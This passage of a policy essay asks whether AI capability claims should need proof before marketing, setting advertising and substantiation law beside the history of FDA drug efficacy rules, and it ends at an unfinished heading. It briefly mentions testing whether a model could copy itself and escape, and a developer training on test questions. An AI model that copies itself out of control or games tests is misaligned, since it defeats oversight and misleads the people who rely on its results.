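# Should AI capability claims require proof of efficacy before marketing?

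## Three ways the law can treat a claim about a product

Companies sell artificial intelligence (AI) largely on claims about what it can do, such as how accurately it detects machine-written text or how much it speeds up office work. No general rule in the United States requires a company to prove such claims to anyone before it starts selling. By contrast, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and reviews medical devices, has seen evidence that the drug works. Advertising law falls between these two approaches. A seller doesn't need permission to make a factual claim, but it must already have evidence for the claim, which it shows only if the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the general ban on deceptive business practices, asks for it. AI sellers now fall mostly under advertising law. Some people want to move them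 closer to drug law by requiring proof of efficacy, meaning proof that a product does what its maker sells it to do.

### What sellers claim

A capability claim is a seller's express or implied statement about what an AI system can do or how well it does it. These claims differ a good deal in what it takes to check them.

A claim that gives a measured figure comes closest to specifying how it should be tested, but the result still depends on the material used in the test. Workado, which sells a detector of AI-written text, advertised accuracy of more than 98 percent. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), an analysis of the company's proposed settlement, testing found accuracy of around 53 percent on non-academic AI-generated text. The complaint alleged that the underlying model could classify only academic writing accurately, while Workado's customers were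 submitting marketing copy.

A comparison ("fixes more bugs than its nearest rival") requires running the same test on both products. A benchmark score, such as an advertised 90 percent on a set of graduate science questions, measures how a model did on fixed tasks under a scoring rule. An accurate score can still be a poor guide to how the model will do on the buyer's own work. It is also unclear how courts would treat a number that most buyers cannot interpret. In *On Puffery*, the Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2019) describes two lawsuits over televisions sold as "1080p", a technical standard for picture resolution. One court held in 2008 that the term made no specific claim to ordinary buyers, because only engineers knew what it meant. Another court doubted that reasoning in 2009, because the maker had printed the term on a specification sheet for consumers. Tushnet sides with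 the later court, because people pay more for a term they take to be factual even if they can't define it, and anyone with the right equipment could show that the claim was false. The same reasoning would cover a benchmark's name on a product page.

Productivity claims concern a person using the tool, so testing the software alone cannot verify them. Microsoft advertised that 67, 70 and 75 percent of users of its Copilot assistant, grouped by how many weeks they had used it, "say they are more productive". The National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, reviewed the claim in *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The figures came from a survey of 885 business users, who rated their agreement with statements about perceived benefits on a five-point scale. The reviewers found that readers would take the claim as objective despite the word "say", and that a survey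 of perceptions did not support an objective claim. They recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. They did not rule on a more concrete claim, that users completed everyday tasks 29 percent faster, because Microsoft had withdrawn it.

The broadest claim is that a system can replace a professional. *AI Washing When Hype Becomes Legal Risk* (2026), from the legal publisher CEB, includes tools "capable of replacing professionals" among the promises that can exceed what the technology can do. No single score can show that a program sold as an accountant does everything a client expects of an accountant, including noticing when something is wrong with the question.

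Sellers can imply any of these claims without stating them. *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny Of AI Advertising Claims* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a baby monitor advertised as "AI-Powered". The National Advertising Division accepted that label because the device contained an AI chip. But the maker's tests showed about 89 percent accuracy in detecting laughter and 78 percent in detecting crying, and detection worked only at certain distances with the infant in frame. The Division concluded that parents could read the advertising as a promise of safety, which the maker had no evidence to support.

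### Puffery

"The smartest assistant" is puffery, vague praise that the law treats as opinion and does not require anyone to prove. Tushnet quotes a federal appeals court's definition, which covers two forms: a boast so exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it, and a claim of superiority so vague that it amounts to opinion. According to a leading treatise, a seller may lie "so long as he says nothing specific".

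The usual justification for allowing puffery is that buyers ignore it. Tushnet points out that courts assert this without evidence, and her best counterexample comes from the FTC. In 1977 the agency ordered the sugar company C&H not to call its sugar superior without substantiation. In 1995 C&H won permission to run lines like "C&H tastes best", on the ground that rivals were gaining from puffery it could not answer. That reasoning assumes that puffery influences buyers.

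The boundary also varies from case to case. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) recalled rejecting a puffery defense for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle", because the phrase made the seller's other exaggerations more believable. Yet Tushnet (2026), in *mix-and-match ad campaign actionable but “instant whitening” claims were mere puffery*, reports that in April 2026 a federal court in California treated "instant whitening" as puffery in a suit over a teeth-whitening product. A buyer could arguably check that claim by looking. AI cases have gone both ways too. The National Law Review's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* (2025) reports that a federal court in California dismissed a suit over "AI washing" (false or exaggerated claims about a product's use of AI or what its AI can do) because the statements were puffery or predictions. In Delaware, the head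 of the state's business court refused to excuse a company on that ground, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026). That dispute concerned investors who had heard that the AI was already a working product, which is easier to check.

The law can require proof even for vague claims. When the FTC surveyed consumers about "green" and "eco-friendly", 61 percent took the words to mean that a product contained recycled materials, and 27 percent that it had no negative environmental impact. The agency then advised sellers not to use such terms without qualification, because hardly any seller could substantiate every reasonable interpretation. It could also survey buyers about what they understand by "AI-powered".

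### One claim under three rules

Suppose a firm advertises that its invoice-reading program "catches 95 percent of billing errors". The engineers have watched the program work and believe the figure, which happens to be right, but nobody has run a proper count. The legal consequences for the firm depend on which rule applies.

| | Falsity rule | Substantiation rule | Pre-market approval |
|---|---|---|---|
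| Who carries the burden | The government, or another plaintiff, must prove the claim false | The seller must hold evidence and produce it on request; the agency must prove a violation | The seller must persuade the agency that the product works |
| When anyone examines the evidence | After the sale, in court | After the claim, if the agency asks | Before the first sale |
| A claim that is true but untested | Lawful | Unlawful, though the agency may decline to sue | The product stays off the market |

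Under a falsity rule the invoice firm is safe, and it would probably be safe for some time even if its figure were wrong. In the California case *National Council Against Health Fraud, Inc. v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, a private group sued a seller of homeopathic remedies over claims for 50 products. The group brought expert testimony that homeopathy in general does not work, but it tested none of the remedies, and it lost. Justice Grignon (2003) refused to make the seller prove its claims, reasoning that the group could have bought the remedies on the open market and tested them, and that its reluctance to pay for tests was no reason to shift the cost. California lets prosecutors, but not private plaintiffs, demand an advertiser's evidence before suing. A prosecutor who goes to court must still prove the claim false or misleading. To prove the invoice firm's figure wrong, somebody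 would have to license the program, assemble invoices with known errors and count the ones it missed.

Under a substantiation rule, the government can challenge a claim by showing that the seller lacked adequate evidence for it, without proving the claim false. The FTC (1984) reasoned in its policy statement on the subject that an objective claim implies that the seller has grounds for it, so a seller with no grounds misleads the buyer even when the product performs. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the *Duke Law Journal*, reports that in a 1972 case against the drug maker Pfizer, the agency declared an unsupported claim unlawful "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true". The evidence must amount to a "reasonable basis", a standard that varies with the claim and the product. For example, a seller who advertises that "tests prove" something must have those tests.

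The FTC would start by sending the invoice firm a private letter asking what evidence the firm had when the advertisement first ran. The firm had none, so it broke the law that day, and testing the claim afterwards cannot undo the violation. A later test can still help, because the FTC says that suing is often inappropriate once later evidence proves a claim true, and that it may use such evidence to narrow an order. An honest but careless firm therefore depends on the agency's discretion.

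Under this rule, the FTC still has the burden of proof, and Grignon wrote that it must prove an advertisement false or misleading. The FTC considers it deceptive to make a claim without adequate evidence, so it can win by showing that the seller lacked that evidence, without testing the product. The Workado complaint made both arguments, alleging that the 98 percent claim was false or misleading or that the company had no adequate support for it. Competitors have a harder case to make. A rival suing the invoice firm under the Lanham Act, the federal statute that lets businesses sue over false advertising, would have to prove the 95 percent figure wrong. If the advertisement had cited tests, the firm would have to identify them, and the rival could win by showing that they did not establish the claim.

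Under pre-market approval, the government decides whether a product may be sold. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* bars anyone from shipping a new drug across state lines without an approved application. The applicant must submit the proposed labeling and full reports of its investigations into whether the drug is safe and effective. The government then has 180 days to approve the application or offer a hearing, unless both sides agree to more time. Amendments passed in 1962 require the evidence of effectiveness (the statutes' word for efficacy) to be "substantial". The Fourth Circuit's *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972) quotes the definition of substantial evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug will have the effect its maker represents. Under such a system, the invoice firm would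 have to design and pay for a controlled trial, submit the results with its sales wording, and wait for approval. Its program would earn nothing in the meantime, even though it works exactly as described. The same wait would protect customers from spending money on another firm's worthless program.

### Rules about claims and rules about products

The falsity rule and the substantiation rule govern what a seller says. If the invoice firm replaces its figure with "the smartest way to handle invoices", both rules mostly stop applying, and it can keep selling the same program with the same error rate. Workado's settlement likewise bars the company from making efficacy claims about its detection products without competent and reliable evidence, but does not bar it from selling a detector.

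Drug law governs the product itself, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by making no claims. The claim still determines what the manufacturer must prove. The manufacturer chooses an intended use, the purpose for which it offers the drug, and must prove that the drug has the claimed effect under the conditions on the label.

Some rules fall between these approaches. The FTC's deception statement treats selling a product as an implied claim that it is fit for its purpose, so it covers even sellers who make no explicit claim. For home insulation, the agency went further by prescribing a test method and requiring sellers to disclose the result in their advertising, but it did not require approval. A legislature could also require approval for particular claims while allowing the product to be sold without them. Whether a rule applies to the claim or to the sale matters legally in the United States,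 where the First Amendment gives commercial speech some protection. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, notes that drug regulation takes effect when a company markets a drug, and suggests that an approval requirement at the point of sale may be preferable for that reason.

### Proof that it works and proof that it is safe

Safety and efficacy are separate questions, and American drug law addressed them 24 years apart. After more than 100 patients died from a medicine containing a poisonous solvent, Congress passed a 1938 law that for the first time required manufacturers to supply evidence of safety before marketing a drug, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Drug Approval Process*. An ineffective drug could still meet that requirement if it was harmless. Congress did not require proof of efficacy until the 1962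 amendments.

Most proposals to license advanced AI resemble the 1938 law. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that he would create an agency to license AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities. He suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape into the wild. The researcher Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed requiring a government license to deploy the most capable models widely, in order to manage risks to public safety. Tests for danger require a developer to show that a model *cannot* do something, whereas an efficacy test requires showing that it can. Workado's detector would have passed any test for danger of this sort, since a program that misjudges blog posts doesn't pose the kind of danger Altman described.

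The AI Now Institute, which collects these proposals, thinks AI policy has focused too much on safety. It argues that regulators have to weigh harms against benefits but lack good evidence of the benefits. That is a sound reason to want efficacy data, but it does not settle whether companies should have to produce the data before selling their products.

### Where the sides divide

Supporters of proof before sale want an agency to review the evidence first, at least for some AI products or claims. Others would keep and enforce the substantiation rule, under which sellers must test their claims before making them but don't need approval. Opponents of new requirements think existing law against deception is enough, and expect pre-market review to do more harm than the exaggeration it prevents. In an essay quoted by the AI Now Institute, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson call an "FDA for algorithms"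 part of a recipe for "technological stagnation".

People disagree partly about values, because they weigh the harm of delaying a useful product against the harm of selling a useless one differently. But much of the disagreement depends on three factual questions. The first is whether enforcement after the sale catches false AI claims often enough, and early enough, to discourage them. If it does, the case for an approval step is weaker. The second is whether anyone can measure the efficacy of a general-purpose model, which companies sell for an open-ended range of tasks rather than one stated use. If nobody knows how to produce that evidence, a seller cannot hold it and an agency cannot approve it. The third is what requiring proof before sale has achieved in medicine, and how much expense and delay it has caused.

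## How American drug law came to require proof of efficacy

In 1906, Congress passed a law against false drug labels. It made the law stricter in 1912, in response to a government defeat in the Supreme Court, and again in 1938 and 1962, in response to medical disasters. The 1962 change required companies to prove that a drug works before selling it, and some people would now like to copy that rule for AI.

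### False labels

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 was the first federal law to ban adulterated and misbranded food and drugs from interstate commerce. According to Lehnhard's *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1973), a drug counted as adulterated if it was sold under a name listed in the official reference works but fell short of the standard printed there, unless the bottle stated its actual strength. It counted as misbranded if its label was false or misleading, if it was passed off as another product, or if the label left out the quantity of alcohol, narcotics or certain other substances. Nobody had to test a medicine before selling it. Government chemists examined samples, and the government could seize the goods or prosecute whoever shipped them.

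Officials at first treated a false promise of a cure like any other false statement. In nearly thirty cases, involving products such as Sure Thing Tonic and Gowan's Pneumonia Cure, the seller pleaded guilty or let the seizure stand. Then a seller in Missouri fought his indictment and won. He sold "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer", a set of six products with names such as "Cancerine", and the government alleged that he knew they were worthless. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the labels were false, or at least misleading, and decided only whether the Act covered false promises of a cure.

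Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, held that the Act did not cover false claims about a medicine's effects. He read it as covering only false statements about a product's identity, possibly including its strength, quality and purity. The offenses listed in the Act, such as selling one article under the name of another, all concerned what was in the package. The Act also punished misbranding even when the seller intended no fraud. Holmes thought it natural to hold sellers responsible for honest mistakes about the contents of their bottles, but a "very different and unlikely step" to punish them for "mistaken praise". He also noted that Congress had left the question of misbranding to the Bureau of Chemistry, which made sense for ingredients but hardly for medical effects. He doubted that Congress wanted to set standards "in regions where opinions are far apart".

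Holmes treated the claim that a drug cured cancer much as courts treat puffery. By the same logic, Workado could have advertised any accuracy figure, as long as its product really was a text detector.

Justice Charles Evans Hughes dissented, joined by two colleagues. He argued that Congress cared about more than ingredients, because it had struck out the Senate's wording, which limited the bill to statements about "constituent ingredients", and added the words "such article". He also addressed the argument that claims of efficacy were matters of opinion. Doctors disagreed about a great deal, and Hughes would have acquitted any seller whose claim was open to real medical dispute. But some claims were "downright falsehoods", and he saw no reason to protect a man who knowingly sold inert tablets as a cure for cancer. His rule would still have reached only the worst cases, since a seller with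 an untested remedy that might conceivably work would have gone free under his rule as well as the majority's.

### Fraudulent labels

Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which prohibited "false and fraudulent" claims of a cure on drug labels. *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States* (1915), with Hughes this time writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, concerned a medicine that the government had tried to seize under the amendment. Because the amendment joined "false" and "fraudulent" with "and", the government had to allege both that the medicine could not cure the diseases named and that the seller intended to deceive. Lehnhard describes intent as extremely difficult to prove and concludes that the amendment had little effect.

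The maker of Banbar promoted it widely for diabetes when insulin was the only effective treatment. The FDA traced many of Banbar's users and found that a large number had died after giving up insulin. According to Waxman (2003), in *A History of Adverse Drug Experiences*, the agency took the maker to court and lost because it could not prove deliberate fraud. The FDA therefore could not stop a manufacturer who honestly believed in his product, even if he had little reason to. The FTC's substantiation rule would now catch such a seller because it requires him to have evidence for his claims, whatever he believes.

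### Safety before sale

In 1933, Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to replace the 1906 Act, and it spent five years in hearings and revisions. One obstacle was that industry groups and others insisted that the FTC, not the FDA, should police drug advertisements. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, a set of historical posters, reports that this dispute held up the bill until Congress clarified the FTC's authority.

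The poisonings of 1937 broke the deadlock. The maker of Elixir Sulfanilamide had dissolved a useful anti-infective drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for taste and color but never tested whether it was poisonous. As FDA historian John Swann explains in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the law did not require any testing before sale. A basic search of the scientific literature would have turned up serious problems with the solvent.

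Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, the FDA had 60 days to object to a company's safety evidence. If it did nothing, the application took effect and the company could start selling the drug. Congress also dropped the requirement to prove fraud, so the FDA could act against a false or misleading claim even if the seller believed it.

As Lehnhard describes it, the manufacturer had to prove that a drug was safe, but the government had to prove that it did not work. The FDA sometimes asked for proof of efficacy when a drug was meant for a deadly disease that doctors could already treat, reasoning that an ineffective drug is unsafe if patients take it instead of one that works. In other cases, the agency could object to a claim and still have to allow the drug onto the market.

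The company Hynson, Westcott & Dunning wanted to sell a drug called Lutrexin for premature labor, threatened and repeated miscarriage, and painful periods. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), the FDA told the company that its studies were not controlled well enough to justify the claims, and urged it not to recommend the drug for miscarriage. But the 1938 Act let the agency judge only safety, so it allowed the application to take effect in the early 1950s. Between 1938 and 1962, 9,457 applications took effect under that law.

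### What the safety rule missed

Congressional committees spent much of the late 1950s and early 1960s examining how companies promoted these drugs. The fullest summary comes from Waxman, a Democratic congressman defending the drug laws against the FDA's own suggestion in 2002 that limits on promotion might violate the First Amendment. He chose his evidence as an advocate but took most of it from testimony and official reports.

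Witnesses told the committees that manufacturers rarely ran adequate tests of efficacy when nobody required them. Doctors could not make up for the missing tests by reading carefully. Ian Stevenson, who headed the department of neurology and psychiatry at the University of Virginia, looked up the seven references in a typical drug advertisement and found that none supported its claim. Two were articles still "in press" that he could not obtain, and three were private communications with the company. The advertisement misrepresented the other two, one of which described an uncontrolled study.

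Enforcement after the sale was slow. FTC figures given to Congress showed that cases against misleading advertising completed between 1955 and 1957 had taken from several months to nine years. By the time the agency stopped one claim, the company had moved on to another, often just as misleading. This evidence bears directly on whether later enforcement can replace an approval step, although it predates the FTC's substantiation rule. At that time, the agency had to show that a claim was false.

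Waxman's most troubling example is diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone that companies sold to prevent miscarriage. A study published in 1953 found that it didn't work, but companies went on promoting it and doctors went on prescribing it. Between five and ten million American women received the drug before the FDA warned against its use in pregnancy in 1971, after researchers had linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who took it. The cancer appeared many years after exposure, so a safety test before sale would probably have missed it. A proper efficacy trial would have kept the drug away from pregnant women by showing that it had no benefit. The case is a strong argument for testing efficacy even when a product looks harmless, but a weaker one for the law Congress eventually passed, which had been in force for nine years when the FDA issued its warning.

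### Prices, thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The efficacy requirement grew out of Senate hearings on high drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who chaired the antitrust subcommittee, opened them in 1959 with patents mainly in mind. A former drug company executive then testified that the industry's advertising was dubious and, worse still, that some of its products didn't work. The FDA's historian says the remark attracted a great deal of attention, and that other witnesses followed with accounts of deceptive promotion. One company had advertised a nitroglycerin product by citing a favorable journal article about a different dosage form.

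The bill Kefauver introduced in 1961 met strong opposition from the drug industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers. Swann traces their objections to provisions that would have given the FDA more control over how investigators tested drugs. Some of Kefauver's fellow Democrats also opposed the bill, and the White House did not support it at first. Another dispute was over who should judge whether a drug works. Abraham Ribicoff, the secretary of health, education and welfare, argued that a doctor's right to decide this for himself meant little unless he could get "truthful and complete information" in the ordinary course of practice.

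Thalidomide revived the bill. A German company had introduced the drug in 1956 as a sedative that seemed much safer than older ones, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States as Kevadon. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, who found the evidence closer to testimonials than to clinical research and saw no data on the effects of long-term use. She returned the application as incomplete before the 60-day review period ended. The company pressed her to approve the drug and appealed to her superior, who backed her. When a British journal linked the drug to nerve damage, she asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy.

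In late 1961 a pediatrician in Germany and a gynecologist in Australia independently connected thalidomide to an outbreak of severe limb defects in newborns. The drug caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide. About 17 of the limb-defect cases were in the United States. In roughly seven of those, the parents had brought the drug in from abroad. Most of the others came from what Merrell called an investigation, in which it had supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors. In July 1962 Kefauver's staff leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*, and the stalled bill began to advance. It became law on October 10, without the price controls Kefauver had wanted.

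Thalidomide had little to do with efficacy. It seemed to work as a sedative, and Kelsey had used the 1938 safety rule to keep it off the American market. The episode did reveal two other weaknesses in the law, since companies could hand out an unapproved drug almost freely by calling it research, and Kevadon would have gone on sale by default if Kelsey had missed her deadline. A safety scandal created the votes for a bill that already contained the efficacy rule. The bill's passage is therefore weak evidence that Congress had accepted the argument for efficacy proof that the hearings had supplied.

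### What the new law required

The 1962 amendments required "substantial evidence" of efficacy and counted only adequate and well-controlled investigations, which made the standard demanding. The term can sound modest in ordinary legal usage, and Congress chose it over a "preponderance" of the evidence, which would have required the evidence for a drug to outweigh the evidence against it.

The FDA later turned this into a list of requirements. A study needed a written plan with a stated objective, a sound method of choosing patients, and steps to reduce bias. It also had to compare the treated patients with a control, such as patients who did not receive the drug, and include an explanation of its statistical analysis. Studies without full controls could support a claim but not be the sole basis for approval. The agency would not consider isolated case reports or "random experience", so a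 manufacturer could no longer rely on doctors who had prescribed a drug for years and were sure that it helped.

Congress also required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold, whereas previously a drug could go on sale if the agency did not object. The change matters most when an agency has too few staff, because reviews it can't finish in time now delay good drugs instead of letting bad ones through.

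The amendments moved prescription drug advertising from the FTC to the FDA, undoing part of the bargain that had allowed the 1938 Act to pass. Advertisements now had to summarize the drug's effectiveness, its side effects and the conditions in which patients should not take it. The FDA could therefore compare a drug's advertising with the evidence it had judged. The FTC kept its authority over advertising for nonprescription drugs.

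Other provisions required companies to report adverse effects and, with some exceptions, required investigators to obtain patients' informed consent. Critics soon argued that the law was delaying useful medicines, and in 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that it had cost patients more than it saved them.

### Testing the drugs already on sale

The new rule also covered most drugs that the FDA had cleared on safety alone since 1938, about 4,000 of which were still on the market. Their makers had two years to assemble evidence of efficacy. After that, the FDA could withdraw approval from any drug that lacked it.

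The FDA did not have the staff to judge so many products, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences to do it. The Academy's *The Drug Efficacy Study* describes 180 specialists working in 30 panels, each responsible for one category of drug. According to the editorial *Cardiovascular Drugs*, two panels shared about 300 products for the heart and circulation. The Academy's *Federal Register Announcement of 9 July, 1966* gave manufacturers 60 days to send in their labels, five to ten key references and any unpublished data. The panels also drew on the FDA's files and on literature their members knew, but they ran no trials. They graded the evidence for each claim for each drug separately, on a scale that ran from "effective" through "probably effective" and "possibly effective" to "ineffective".

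The FDA puts the total at about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses. The panels found only 12 percent of the drugs effective for all their claims. But by 1984, when the agency had nearly finished acting on the panels' reports, it had judged only about a third of the drugs ineffective.

These two results are consistent because they count different things. Suppose a company sold a drug for four conditions and had good evidence for one of them. The drug would fall outside the 12 percent because three of its claims failed, and outside the ineffective third because one held up. On these figures, more than half of the drugs fell in this middle group. The evidence also changed between the two counts. The panels finished in 1969 using the data that existed then, while the FDA spent the next 15 years reviewing new data, designing further trials where necessary and fighting manufacturers in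 hearings and in court. The FDA also had to convert the panels' range of grades into a yes or no.

Some of the variation comes from using different totals. The U.S. Supreme Court counted 434 drugs that were effective for every claimed use. That is about 11 percent of the 4,000 drugs it mentioned, but nearly 13 percent of the FDA's 3,400 formulations.

The figures for individual claims are harder to reconcile. On the FDA's posters, 40 percent of the uses are rated below "effective". The Supreme Court reported that 70 percent of about 16,500 claims lacked substantial evidence, and Waxman gives a figure of more than 80 percent. None of these sources shows its calculation. They most likely used different cutoffs, since a claim graded "probably effective" can count as a pass or a failure. Even the lowest figure means that thousands of claims on drug labels had inadequate support.

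Waxman gives the exact count for the final third as 1,099 of 3,443 drugs, including some of the 200 best sellers. The FDA's formal finding in such cases was that a drug lacked substantial evidence of efficacy, so some of these drugs may still have worked. But their makers had sold them for years, with strong reason to produce a good trial and as long as two decades to do it. When a company in that position still lacks such evidence, the most plausible explanation is usually that the drug did not do much.

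Removing drugs from the market took much longer than grading them. *FDA and Panalba* (Mintz, 1969) reports that five panels reviewed products that combined one antibiotic with another, or with a related class of drug, in fixed proportions. Upjohn went to court to keep one of these combinations, Panalba, on sale. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists final decisions as late as April 2022, and a few cases are still open, including one from the 1970s on a drug called Donnatal. Companies may keep selling the drugs while these cases are open. An efficacy rule for AI would face the same difficulty, because so many products are already on the market and companies replace them far more often than drug makers did.

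### The evidence standard in court

The maker of Lutrexin, one of the drugs under review, sent the panel a list of published articles, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The panel found the drug's claims inappropriate or unwarranted without further documentation. The FDA asked for more data and judged what it received inadequate. It then withdrew approval without a hearing, on the ground that the company had offered no adequate and well-controlled study to discuss at one, and the company sued.

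In *Weinberger v. Hynson*, decided in June 1973, the Supreme Court upheld the FDA's rules on evidence. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that Congress had worried about relying on doctors' impressions, which "no matter how fervently held, are treacherous". Holmes had thought in 1911 that Congress would stay out of questions on which medical opinion was divided, but the law Douglas was applying no longer allowed even widely shared medical opinion to settle them.

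The Court also let the FDA refuse a hearing to any company whose submission plainly contained no study of the required kind. The panels had questioned the great majority of drugs, and Douglas reasoned that the agency would never clear the market of ineffective ones if every manufacturer could demand a full hearing with no such study to present. He noted that a single application ran to about 30 volumes, a stack 10 to 12 feet high.

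Hynson also argued that Lutrexin was exempt because the law applied to "new" drugs, and a drug stopped being new once experts generally recognized it as safe and effective. The company offered doctors' testimony that Lutrexin had reached that point. The Court ruled that experts' agreement counted only if it rested on substantial evidence. Otherwise a company could use a drug's reputation to avoid the test, which Congress had written because reputations were unreliable. The Court also allowed the FDA to apply one ruling to every copy of a drug, as long as each manufacturer had a chance to be heard. By one estimate, there were five identical or similar products for every drug with its own application, and many of their makers had never applied to the agency.

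Hynson did get its hearing. The justices disagreed about the quality of its submission, but a majority thought it contained enough to justify one, and they left the FDA to decide whether Lutrexin worked.

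## The case for proof before sale

The argument for making AI companies prove their claims before they sell rests on four premises. Buyers can't judge the products for themselves. Sellers won't produce good evidence unless the sale depends on it. Penalties come too late and are too small to make sellers produce it. Requiring tests will lead to good tests, even where none exist today. If all four premises hold, only an agency that can block the sale will find out in time whether a product works.

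Opponents dispute all four premises. *The case against new requirements* covers whether buyers need the help, and *The case for evidence held by the seller* covers whether a lighter rule would get the same evidence from companies. *What the enforcement record shows* examines the premise about penalties. *Whether the efficacy of a general-purpose model can be tested* examines the premise about tests for AI, and *What proof before sale has achieved and cost in medicine* examines it for drugs.

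No single author makes the whole argument. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) called for an agency to approve algorithms that could seriously hurt people. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, collected evidence that many AI products don't work, but did not ask for an approval agency. The AI Now Institute's 2024 study of the FDA supplies most of the reasoning about incentives. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, examined whether approval could work for the most advanced models and found serious problems. All four texts predate 2025, and AI systems have become far more capable since.

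### What buyers can't see

Raji and colleagues selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, using a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies that journalists had helped compile. They sorted the failures into four classes. Testing before sale would have helped more with some classes than with others.

| Class of failure | Example | Would a test before sale have caught it? |
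|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks: no available data could support the prediction | Software that claims to infer criminality from a face | Only if reviewers questioned the test itself, since biased crime records can make such software look accurate |
| Engineering failures: the developer designed or built the system badly | Idaho's formula for Medicaid assistance, whose developers had to throw out two-thirds of their records as faulty | Probably |
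| Failures after deployment: the system meets conditions its developer didn't plan for | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photos in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches | Only if the test copied real use |
| Communication failures: the seller overstates or misdescribes what the system does | ScaleFactor sold AI that could replace accountants, while human accountants did most of the work | Yes, if reviewers compared the claim with the evidence |

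Many of the customers were large organizations that might have been expected to protect themselves. In 2014 the BBC exposed organized cheating on the English tests foreign students took for British visas. The testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had taken the test for someone else. It classified 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 percent as questionable. The Home Office, which is in charge of immigration, began canceling visas even though it lacked the expertise to check these results and at first consulted no independent expert. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 percent, or from a few hundred wrong results to many thousands.

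Police departments had similar trouble with Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran it on its default setting and found that it matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that police should use a stricter setting. According to Raji and colleagues, Amazon had used the looser setting in its promotion and put the advice to change it in manuals that users did not read.

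In both cases the software produced an answer that the customer could not independently check. A Workado customer who pasted in a blog post and got the result that a human had probably written it was in the same position. Tutt thinks this separates complex algorithms from most products, whose benefits and risks people can easily assess. Some algorithms also fail rarely but badly, or do slight harm over a long time, so a buyer may learn little from years of satisfactory use.

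The AI Now Institute adds that the organization that buys an AI system often doesn't suffer from its mistakes. Employers, banks and police forces use these systems on people who had no part in choosing them and may not know they exist. The students had far more reason than the Home Office to care whether the voice recognition worked. Better information for buyers won't solve this problem, because a buyer can understand the error rate and still accept it.

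The evidence for this premise is limited. A database of publicized failures can show how AI products fail, but not what share of them fail. The cases also end in 2021, before chatbots went on general sale, so they don't show that most AI products fail today. Buyers can judge some products quite well. A programmer, for example, soon finds out whether a coding assistant writes code that runs. The premise is strongest for systems that detect, diagnose, screen or predict, because buyers learn the right answer late or not at all.

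### Why sellers leave the tests undone

Amy Kapczynski, a law professor who advised AI Now on its study, has pointed out that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. To get a drug onto the market, a company had to pay for research, document its reasoning and hand over the results. The FDA passed much of this on to doctors, researchers and other regulators, and a field of expertise grew up around it. On this view, approval not only keeps bad drugs off the market but also produces knowledge that nobody would otherwise have paid for.

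A careful trial costs money, rivals can learn from it, and it may show that the product doesn't work. A company that can sell its product without a trial has little reason to run one, and drug makers seldom did before 1962.

*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) presents a formal version of the argument. In its model, a company runs an experiment on its product, then either withdraws the product or submits it to a regulator, who sees the result and approves or rejects it. Buyers gain confidence because the compulsory experiment reduces their uncertainty about the product and because the worst products never reach them. They may therefore buy more of a regulated product than they would of an unregulated one, so approval can help honest sellers as well as buyers.

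The model assumes that experiments are unbiased and that nobody can predict their results. A developer who has trained its AI system on the test questions would violate both assumptions.

Supporters can argue that AI companies publish many test results but choose which evidence to produce. Microsoft asked Copilot users whether they felt more productive, which is easier than measuring their work. Raji and colleagues describe an earlier case, in which Microsoft announced in 2018 that its software translated Chinese into English as accurately as people did. Outside researchers found that the software fell short of expert translators when they compared whole documents instead of isolated sentences. They corrected the claim without a government agency, but Raji and colleagues noted in 2022 that it was still prominent in Microsoft's press material.

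AI Now makes a similar complaint about red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It objects that the company chooses the methods and measures, and that the exercise covers only risks.

### Why penalties might not be enough

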